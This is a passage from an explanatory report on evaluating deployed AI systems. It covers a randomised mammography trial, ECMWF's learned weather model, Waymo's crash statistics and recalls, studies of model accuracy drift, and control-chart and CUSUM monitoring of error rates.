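A randomised trial assigns the AI by chance, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

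In earlier results, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*. But some of the extra cancers might have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, and the new procedure could still have missed more of the dangerous ones.

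The researchers therefore waited for the interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and reports that the researchers excluded only 19 women from the analysis.

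Those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, a reduction of 12%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% fewer interval cancers to 19% more. The trial was designed to test whether the new procedure was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and it showed that it was. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* treats the 12% reduction as established. Femtech Insider also reports a 27% reduction in aggressive interval cancers, based on even fewer cases.

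The trial's result for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detects, is easier to misread, because detecting more cancers raises sensitivity even if screening misses just as many as before. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that sensitivity was 73.8% without AI and significantly higher with it, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The control group's figures imply about 262 cancers detected and 93 missed. With 29% more detected and still 93 missed, sensitivity would rise to 78%, so the interval-cancer rate is better evidence about misses.

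MASAI has most of the elements in the table, and its randomised design deals with unknown differences between groups better than any other design. Its result applies to radiologists working with one product in one country's screening programme, so it does not show what would happen if the AI read mammograms alone. Researchers also have to wait two years for the outcome, and the version they tested may be out of date by then.

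A trial to measure very rare failures may be too large for one hospital. Suppose radiologists alone miss a dangerous finding on 2 scans in 10,000, and the X-ray system would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 235,000 scans in each group. Filling both groups would take the hospital nine years. Ten similar hospitals could do it in one year if they all used the same version of the system.

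### Scoring weather forecasts every day

Long-run performance is easier to study in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its learned model, AIFS, into operational service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in mid-2025. Both run alongside the centre's physics-based model, IFS, so the centre can compare learned and physics-based forecasts of the same weather. It can score each forecast within days and, unlike a sepsis alert, a forecast cannot affect the outcome it predicts.

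ECMWF (2026) compares the two ensembles using the continuous ranked probability score. This is the average distance between the ensemble's members and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members (counting each member's pairing with itself). Suppose a two-member ensemble forecasts 10°C and 14°C, and the temperature turns out to be 13°C. The members are wrong by 2 degrees on average, the average distance between pairs is also 2, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. An ensemble of 6°C and 18°C has the same average forecast but scores 6 − 3 = 3. Lower scores are better, so an ensemble is penalized if its members are spread too widely or if they cluster around a wrong value.

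AIFS has a good but short record. In a presentation on the model, ECMWF (2026) describes its performance as very good at first, but then reports a fault in the rain forecasts that staff nicknamed "rain pox". The fault reached users even though the centre had compared candidate versions with both an older AIFS and IFS before release. Magnusson, from the centre's evaluation team, describes AIFS in slides as very skilful at predicting large-scale weather patterns, but says that it underestimates or otherwise misjudges the magnitude of some kinds of extreme weather. The team continues to look for strange behaviour as well as calculating scores, which is sensible because a fault confined to certain places or variables may barely affect an average.

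ECMWF introduced a second version of AIFS in 2026, and *Newsletter No. 187* (ECMWF, 2026) reports performance gains. ECMWF also intends to keep its physics-based model, so there will still be a non-AI system to compare AIFS against. A hospital would lose that kind of comparison if its radiologists stopped reading scans without the AI.

A study that scores forecasts daily still needs to cover a long period. In Climate Impact Company's 30-day comparison, *Comparing AI Vs. Dynamic Models 2-Meter Temperature Forecasts North America and Europe* (2026), learned models generally led in North America, while physics-based ones led in Europe. A month provides thousands of temperature readings, but neighbouring stations and successive days share the same weather, so the number of independent tests is much smaller. It also covers only part of one season, and Haiden (2026) shows that errors in ECMWF's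 night-time temperature forecasts depend strongly on the season.

The outcomes also have to be independent of the data the model learned from. AIFS learned from ERA5 and from the centre's own reconstructions of current weather. If the centre scores it against those reconstructions, the model can get credit for reproducing their errors. Thermometer readings at weather stations are a better check. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that rankings changed when they replaced the reference data, so this is a practical concern.

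A hospital could copy the paired part of this design by having the X-ray system and a radiologist each read every scan, with neither given the other's result beforehand. Only the scans on which they disagree can show that one is better, so the hospital could label those most carefully. It would still need to check some of the scans on which they agree, because both may have missed the same finding.

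### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo compares its robotaxis' crash rate with an estimate of the rate human drivers would have had over the same distance. A direct comparison isn't available, because a robotaxi and a human driver can't go through the same traffic at the same moment, and nobody has randomised trips between them on a large scale. Waymo's online safety hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas, up to the end of June 2026.

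The main outcome is a crash that seriously injures or kills anyone inside or outside the Waymo. Waymo had 0.01 such crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The hub also reports the difference as 55 fewer crashes, a 95% reduction. These figures imply that Waymo had 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Because the count is so small, its statistical uncertainty is large. The hub calculates intervals for crash rates from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer crashes if the true average for this distance were 8.8, and the same chance of seeing three or more if it were 0.6. The 95% interval is therefore 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or about 1% to 15% of the 58 expected, so even at the upper end Waymo's rate is about 85% lower than the benchmark.

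The same calculation for each area, treating the human rate as exactly known, gives:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.3–59% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 33 | 1–22% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10 | 0–37% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 0–103% |
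| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 0–194% |

The hub lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none over the same distance. The counts are larger for crashes with any reported injury. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 of these across all five areas, and Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer.

### How the benchmark was built

The benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then makes two corrections.

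The first correction is for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, whereas human drivers do not report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that police records omit 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may differ between cities. Waymo does not apply the correction to serious crashes, so it does not affect the 95% reduction reported for them.

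The second correction is for road mix. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 3. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix. A Waymo rate of 4 would then be better than the benchmark, although worse than the city's average. The hub applies this weighting to small areas of each city. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the hub cannot adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

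Both crash rates also need to use the same unit. Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash, so it compares them with human-driven vehicles that crash, not with the number of crashes. These counts differ because a crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so an analyst who compared Waymo's rate with the first figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are on this measure.

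Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, to match the police records. A crash would therefore not count if a robotaxi braked suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it.

The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 report about a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. The SUV's driver was taken to hospital with serious injuries. Such a crash counts against Waymo if the police grade the injury as incapacitating.

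That condition creates a delay. If Waymo cannot get the police report before publication, the hub marks the crash as "unknown" for serious injury. Waymo announced 92% fewer serious crashes after 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and 94% fewer after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Both figures, and the latest 95%, are consistent with a total of three crashes. The apparent improvement therefore came from driving about 100 million more miles without adding a serious crash to the total, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. Late police reports may explain a little of this. If five unknown cases later proved serious, the total would be eight and the reduction would still be large, at 86%.

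### What the record can say about deaths

The hub does not report deaths separately, but its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. The comparison is crude because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

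If none of the three Waymo crashes had been fatal, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. If all three had been fatal, the 95% interval for Waymo's death rate would run from about a fifth of the human rate to three times the human rate. Either way, the record does not establish that Waymo's death rate is lower.

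Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. It offers indirect evidence from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is relevant evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a robotaxi would make, because the sample included none.

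### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose the method and did the calculations, so outsiders have reason to be wary. The company replies that the crashes come from mandatory reports to NHTSA, that anyone can download the mileage and case lists, and that its methods have passed peer review. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute praised the care of the comparison and the consistency between cities, though Waymo published her remarks on its own blog.

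A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Like Waymo's own result, this favors Waymo, but the reduction is smaller and covers crashes in general, not only those with injuries. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) names Austin as the exception, whereas Waymo's hub shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. Austin has 8% of the miles and little effect on the pooled figure, so an assessor there should look into the disagreement before relying on either number.

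*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the institute considers Waymo's data promising but narrow, and that an insurers' association wants credible data on claims, including their causes and repair costs. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Claims are a useful second outcome because insurers record them for their own purposes, but Waymo collaborated on this analysis as well.

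Critics can also object that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect present traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A comparison with present traffic shows whether a city is safer with robotaxis, but not whether a passenger is safer in one than with a careful driver. In the Swiss Re study, comparing Waymo's cars with recent car models reduced their advantage only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so newer safety equipment explains little of it.

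When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can request information from a remote human assistant, so the measured crash rate reflects the software and the assistants together. This matters more to an assessor than whether the cars count as autonomous, though Waymo says an independent audit found that they do and that the assistance follows industry practice. If Waymo had fewer assistants per car, the old record would be weaker evidence, so a good study would log how often the cars request help and how long they wait for it.

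Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part, and that most of the miles are recent. Both points are correct, but pooling can conceal a fault that one release introduces. In 2025, for example, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus that was letting children on or off, then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this fault to software released on or after August 20 that year and before November 5.

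### Failures without a crash

The hub compares crashes only on surface streets, so its figures provide little information about freeways. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (Motor1, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 after its cars entered closed freeways at least 13 times, seven in San Francisco and six in Phoenix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that even after the corrections, there were eight more incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9.

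California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. It called the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones an imminent hazard, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. On the same day, it issued a second recall over cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents.

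These findings limit how far the 95% figure can be extended, though they don't contradict it. Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), but the hub's comparison covers only five areas. New conditions can also expose new faults in familiar cities. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from another recall, describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

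A study that counts only crashes would miss most of these failures. Yarin and Anand (2026) argue more broadly in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for passengers or bystanders without the car hitting anything. An assessor should therefore specify some dangerous events in advance, such as entering a construction zone, and count how often each happens per occasion on which it could happen. For school buses, the assessor should divide the number of failures by the number of stopped buses the cars encounter, because millions of miles driven at night or in the school holidays provide no evidence of how the cars behave around stopped buses.

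The latest investigation shows why that denominator matters. Waymo finished installing its school-bus correction on November 17, 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles a year later because most of the incidents it identified came after the correction was installed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which adds that the total number of incidents is withheld from the public.

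Incidents continued after November 17, so the correction did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been in use for only about three months by then. If 40 of 100 incidents had occurred in those three months and 60 in the next nine, the monthly rate would have halved, even though most incidents came after the correction. Waymo's lack of citations is also incomplete evidence, because a citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it. To judge the correction, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met under each software version and how many they passed.

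## How models have changed in accuracy over years of use

Waymo's record pools many software versions, so it does not show how the accuracy of a single unchanged model shifts over time. Researchers have followed unchanged models for years, mostly in hospitals. Accuracy has usually declined, but at very different rates, and some models have stayed about as accurate as they were.

### Google Flu Trends

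Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, based on people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually reports this figure about two weeks late. From 50 million search terms, Google's engineers chose those whose frequency best matched 1,152 past CDC figures. With so many candidates, some terms matched by chance, or only because they were also popular in winter. The engineers removed some of these by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, but the model still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

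In 2009, Google revised Flu Trends, its model for estimating rates of flu-like illness from searches. From August 2011, the revised model was too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 journalists reported that its estimates had reached more than double the CDC's. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple forecast based on the CDC's earlier figures and the time of year. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

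Google's repeated changes to its search engine are a more likely cause of the overestimates than alarming news coverage, which may have prompted some extra searches but cannot explain more than two years of error. In June 2011 the company reported that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have produced more flu-related searches without any more flu, which would be a concept shift. Outsiders could not confirm this because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. But they could see that each week's error predicted the next week's, so regular recalibration against the CDC's figures would have removed much of the error.

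### Ranking usually lasts longer than calibration

Hospital models have tended to decline more slowly. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about equally well, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, according to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. But they increasingly overestimated the risk, while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would by then have overestimated the risk by about a quarter.

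A model can still rank patients correctly after such a change. If better care halves everyone's risk, the same patient is still most at risk, but every probability the model gives is double what it should be.

The overestimates grew in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found a partial exception in one regression model that predicted death within 30 days. That model, which penalized large weights, drifted about as little as the random forest.

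Later studies also find that calibration changes more than ranking. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss, unchanged, to US health surveys up to 2024. Its AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850, but its predicted number of cases went from almost exactly right to about 27% too high. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found stable AUCs for models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but this did not affect the models' usefulness, as measured by weighing correct alarms against false ones.

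In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in routine use at one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table shows AUC and calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

| System's task | AUC: before release / first six months / later | Calibration slope: before release / first six months / later |
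|---|---|---|
| Predicting transfer to intensive care | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Supporting diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| Predicting bad outcomes from CT and MRI scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUC had barely changed. The scan-based system lost more of its ranking ability and less of its calibration, so a hospital needs to track both. Some of the initial drop probably came from the move from test data to live use, which makes the change after the first six months better evidence of ageing.

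### How common decline is

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for declining accuracy across 32 data sets. These covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, delays at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four types of model on each data set, from a linear regression to a neural network, for a total of 128 combinations. In thousands of simulated releases, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on later data, and divided its later squared error by its squared error at release.

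Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the combinations. This figure doesn't measure how large the declines were, and 26 of the 32 data sets concern airports or stocks. Some declines may also be specific to the task. For example, a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so one trained on a year of stock prices cannot predict a price above that year's highest.

Some individual models kept their accuracy for several years, while others failed abruptly after a long period of good performance. On one data set, a neural network began to degrade after a year and a linear regression remained accurate, the reverse of what Davis and colleagues found for kidney injury. The type of model is therefore a poor guide to how its accuracy will change. In other cases, typical errors stayed small but the gap between the better and worse results widened, which an average would hide.

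A fixed model's expected error is an average over the joint distribution of inputs and answers, so it cannot change unless that distribution changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude, from data chosen for having no abrupt changes in the outcome, that drift in the data cannot fully explain ageing. The outcome may look steady while its relation to the inputs shifts. Their practical advice is still sound, because an assessor who sees no obvious drift cannot assume that the model is still accurate.

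Some systems in use have shown no decline. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) reports on a hospital's first three years with an AI for lung nodules. The yearly share of modified diagnoses was 7.2%, 8.4% and 6.1%, with no significant trend. This is indirect evidence, since the share also depends on how the hospital's doctors work. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports stable performance for a live warning system, based on an informal eight-month extension of the study.

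These published cases are not a random sample of deployed models, so nobody can calculate from them what share become less accurate. Google Flu Trends became famous because it failed and because anyone could compare its estimates with official figures. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who had analysed its errors, stressed in a 2014 piece titled *Twitter* that not all big-data projects have the same problems.

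Other gaps could bias the sample the opposite way. If nobody monitors a system, there is no record of its decline. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), ten participants were not monitoring their AI, often because it was not yet in wide use. Kopanitsa excluded systems that the organization had retrained or given new thresholds, and these may include the ones that declined fastest. Lenders and other companies have little reason to publish how their models perform over time. Even in medicine, the evidence comes from few places. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) found 572 studies of models for intensive care, only 84 of which tested the model on outside data. Two US data sets accounted for 83% of those.

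### What causes the changes

In the hospitals Davis and colleagues studied, patients became older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, yet fewer developed kidney injury. This decline was strongly linked to the models' growing overestimates of risk. Changes in how risk factors related to kidney injury coincided with the differences between types of model.

New instruments and software can alter a model's inputs overnight, as when the mammography upgrade tripled an unchanged AI's recall rate.

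Changes in professional practice can also make a model less accurate. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe how it performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients, and probably helped more of them to survive. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no lasting decline.

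A change in how data are recorded can cut off a model's inputs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own radiology algorithms. One that maps nerve fibres in MRI scans stopped running because someone had changed the description attached to the scans and the routing software no longer recognized them. Staff noticed because the weekly count of runs fell to zero.

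Partial losses are harder to see. In Kopanitsa's systems, calibration worsened as more inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing when the prediction was made. Calibration was much more strongly associated with missing inputs than with patient demographics. Data from four systems at one organization are not enough to establish a cause, but missing inputs are easy to count.

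People may adapt to a system that measures them. When political campaigns and companies learned that news media were monitoring Twitter, they worked to make their candidates and products trend. This manipulation is documented, but nobody measured how much accuracy any model lost because of it. Doctors who act on a model's warnings can also prevent the outcomes it predicts.

A model's accuracy can hold steady for years and then fall when conditions change suddenly. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that estimates each US veteran's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. They recalculated it for 7.2 million veterans, using the original 2016 formula. The score's accuracy did not decline significantly from 2016 to 2018. The pandemic then changed how often veterans visited clinics, used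 telehealth and stayed in hospital, and several measures of accuracy worsened. Refitting the score without the inputs that had shifted most did not help.

### Telling an ageing model from a harder task

A model's results can worsen because the outcome it predicts has become rarer, rather than because the model has aged. The veterans' score flags the tenth of patients at highest risk. The share of flagged patients who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Among all patients, the share fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. In 2016 the score flagged 48.4% of the patients who had such an outcome. If that percentage had stayed the same, about 14.4% of the flagged patients in 2020 would have had one (0.484 × 2.97% / 10%). The lower overall rate therefore explains nearly all of the fall. The score still identified high-risk patients about as well as before,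 although its probabilities were inaccurate for those at highest risk.

Most changes are too complicated for such a calculation. A more general method is to fit a new model to recent data in the same way as the old one, then test both on recent cases that were not used to fit either. If the new model does much better, the old one has become outdated. If it does no better, the task has become harder and retraining will not help.

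Suppose the X-ray system's error rate was 5% at release and is 8% three years later. The developer trains a new model and tests both on the same 2,000 recent scans. The old model gets 160 wrong (8%) and the new one gets 120 wrong (6%). Two points of the three-point rise come from the old model's ageing and one comes from harder scans, perhaps because more are now taken at the bedside.

Testing both models on the same scans makes the comparison more precise. Suppose both are wrong on 90 scans, only the old one on 70, and only the fresh one on 30. The 90 shared errors cancel out, so the standard error of the difference depends only on the other 100 scans and is about √100 = 10 scans. The old model makes 40 more errors than the fresh one, and the 95% interval for the effect of ageing is about 20 to 60 scans, or one to three percentage points.

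If the developer also improves the training method or uses more data, part of the fresh model's advantage will come from those changes. If there are too few recent scans to train on, the fresh model will do badly and hide the old model's ageing. Networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently, so the developer should fit several fresh models. The comparison also cannot detect a change in how often the model misses dangerous findings, because only about 20 of the 2,000 scans would show one.

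*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to compare neural networks trained on patients from 2008–2010 with others trained on patients from 2017–2019. Both were tested on different patients from the later period. The networks trained on the earlier patients had an AUC 0.090 lower for predicting sepsis. The gap was smaller for predicting deaths or ventilator use, so models from the same hospital and period lost different amounts of accuracy depending on what they predicted. Training methods designed to find patterns that last did no better overall than ordinary training on the same years.

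A model's accuracy can also decline slowly. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, used records from 15 Hong Kong hospitals to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested all ten on patients from 2018. In predicting deaths, the 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852 and the 2017 model had 0.878. The 2013 model had the highest, at 0.881, so a model trained on data five years old did as well as one trained on the previous year's.

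A model can become outdated even while its score improves. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) took a model fitted to emergency patients from 2016–2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. The model's average AUC rose from 0.860 in the original data to 0.875, but a model retrained every six months averaged 0.893 over the same period. Unless the retrained model did better only because it had more data, the task had become easier and the old model had missed part of the gain. The old model's average error in predicting the hospital's daily bed needs also rose, from almost zero to 7.4.

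### How far past stability supports a forecast

Suppose the X-ray system has kept the same error rate for five years. If damaging changes occur at a constant rate, the formula for failure-free operation, t₀/(t₀ + t), gives a 5/6 chance, or 83%, of another stable year. The formula doesn't account for planned changes, so if the hospital plans to replace all its scanners next year, it should be less than 83% confident.

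A record of a system's accuracy is more useful if it also lists what changed while accuracy stayed steady. If the hospital replaced two scanners and had an unusually severe flu season, and the error rate stayed at 5%, the hospital has some evidence that such changes don't make the system less accurate. Five years without any relevant change would not provide that evidence. The veterans' score performed steadily from 2016 to 2018, but its inputs barely changed in those years, so its record could not show how it would perform in the pandemic.

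Bridge engineers can use mechanics to work out which changes to monitor. Nobody can draw up a complete list of such changes for a neural network, so a hospital using one may fail to record a change that affects its accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues argue that even good results at dozens of sites would not guarantee that a model will work at the next site or keep working as populations change.

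Stability in one model is also weak evidence that another will be stable, since Vela and colleagues saw two models age differently on the same data. If the X-ray system's version, scanners, patients and procedures stay the same, five stable years are a good reason to expect an error rate of about 5% next month. They are a much weaker reason to expect that rate in another five years, so the hospital has to keep checking.

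## Detecting a decline when outcomes are known

The X-ray system's measured error rate will vary from week to week even if nothing has changed. Suppose radiologists check a random 50 of the hospital's 1,000 weekly scans, and the true error rate is 5%. They will find no errors in about 8% of weeks and five or more in about 10%. If an alarm goes off after every bad week, staff will soon ignore it. But requiring overwhelming evidence before raising an alarm may let a real decline continue for months.

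Two averages describe this trade-off. They are the time between false alarms while the system's accuracy is unchanged, and the detection delay, which is the time or number of cases between a real decline and the alarm. With a given method and number of checks, a hospital can shorten the delay only by accepting more false alarms. In the examples below, the hospital accepts about one false alarm in two years and wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%. Radiologists determine the outcome labels within days.

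### Control charts

A control chart plots each week's error rate against a limit that chance alone should rarely exceed. For a normal error rate p and n checked scans, the usual upper limit is

p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, the limit is 14.2%, so eight errors in a week trigger the alarm. False alarms then occur about once in six years, but a rise in the error rate to 8% takes 23 weeks to detect on average. If seven errors trigger the alarm, the average delay falls to ten weeks, but a false alarm occurs about every 85 weeks.

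The calculation assumes that the normal rate is known, that errors are independent and that the mix of scans is stable. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall treat maintenance as a separate phase of using a chart. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, may well need to revise its chart's limits.

Because the chart treats each week separately, it would never flag a long run of weeks with five or six errors each. Extra rules can detect a run of points on one side of the average, or a steady climb. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes a radiotherapy department that applied two such rules to outlines of organs and bones drawn by AI. Using these rules, the researchers found a lasting shift for the humerus, the upper arm bone, but no other shift that they could link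 to changed data or to staff trusting the AI too much.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues traced a spike on one usage chart to a single new user who had been clicking on the wrong algorithm's results.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence across weeks. An error is 1.6 times as likely at an 8% error rate as at 5%, so each error adds ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470. Each correct reading adds ln(0.92/0.95), which is −0.032. After scan n the sum is

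Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ),

where wₙ is 0.470 or −0.032. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold h. About 15 correct readings cancel one error. Before it hits the floor of zero, the sum falls by an average of 0.0070 per scan at the old error rate, and it rises by 0.0081 at the new one. The floor stops a long good record from building up credit that would hide a later decline.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) show in *E-detectors* that setting h to ln(N) guarantees an average of at least N scans between false alarms. If radiologists check 50 scans a week, an average of at least two years between false alarms requires an N of 5,200 and a threshold of 8.56. Dividing that threshold by the average gain of 0.0081 per scan gives a first estimate of the delay, about 1,060 checked scans or 21 weeks. If radiologists check all 1,000 scans each week, the threshold rises to 11.55 and the delay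 falls to about a week and a half.

But the guarantee is only a lower limit. If the scans are independent, a threshold of 8.56 would produce a false alarm about once in three centuries, so the hospital would be waiting much longer than it needs to. A better approximation uses H, which is h plus about 0.16 to allow for the sum overshooting the threshold:

scans between false alarms ≈ (e^H − H − 1)/0.0070

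scans until detection ≈ (H − 1 + e^−H)/0.0081.

Setting the first quantity to two years of checks gives these results:

| Scans checked per week | Threshold h | Average delay in checked scans | Average delay in weeks | Errors on all scans before the alarm | Errors beyond the normal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 340 | 7 | 540 | 200 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 500 | 2.5 | 200 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 690 | 0.7 | 55 | 21 |

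With 50 checks a week, the CUSUM takes seven weeks to detect the decline, compared with ten for the control chart, and has slightly fewer false alarms. The control chart is still useful for sudden large failures, which show up in a single week.

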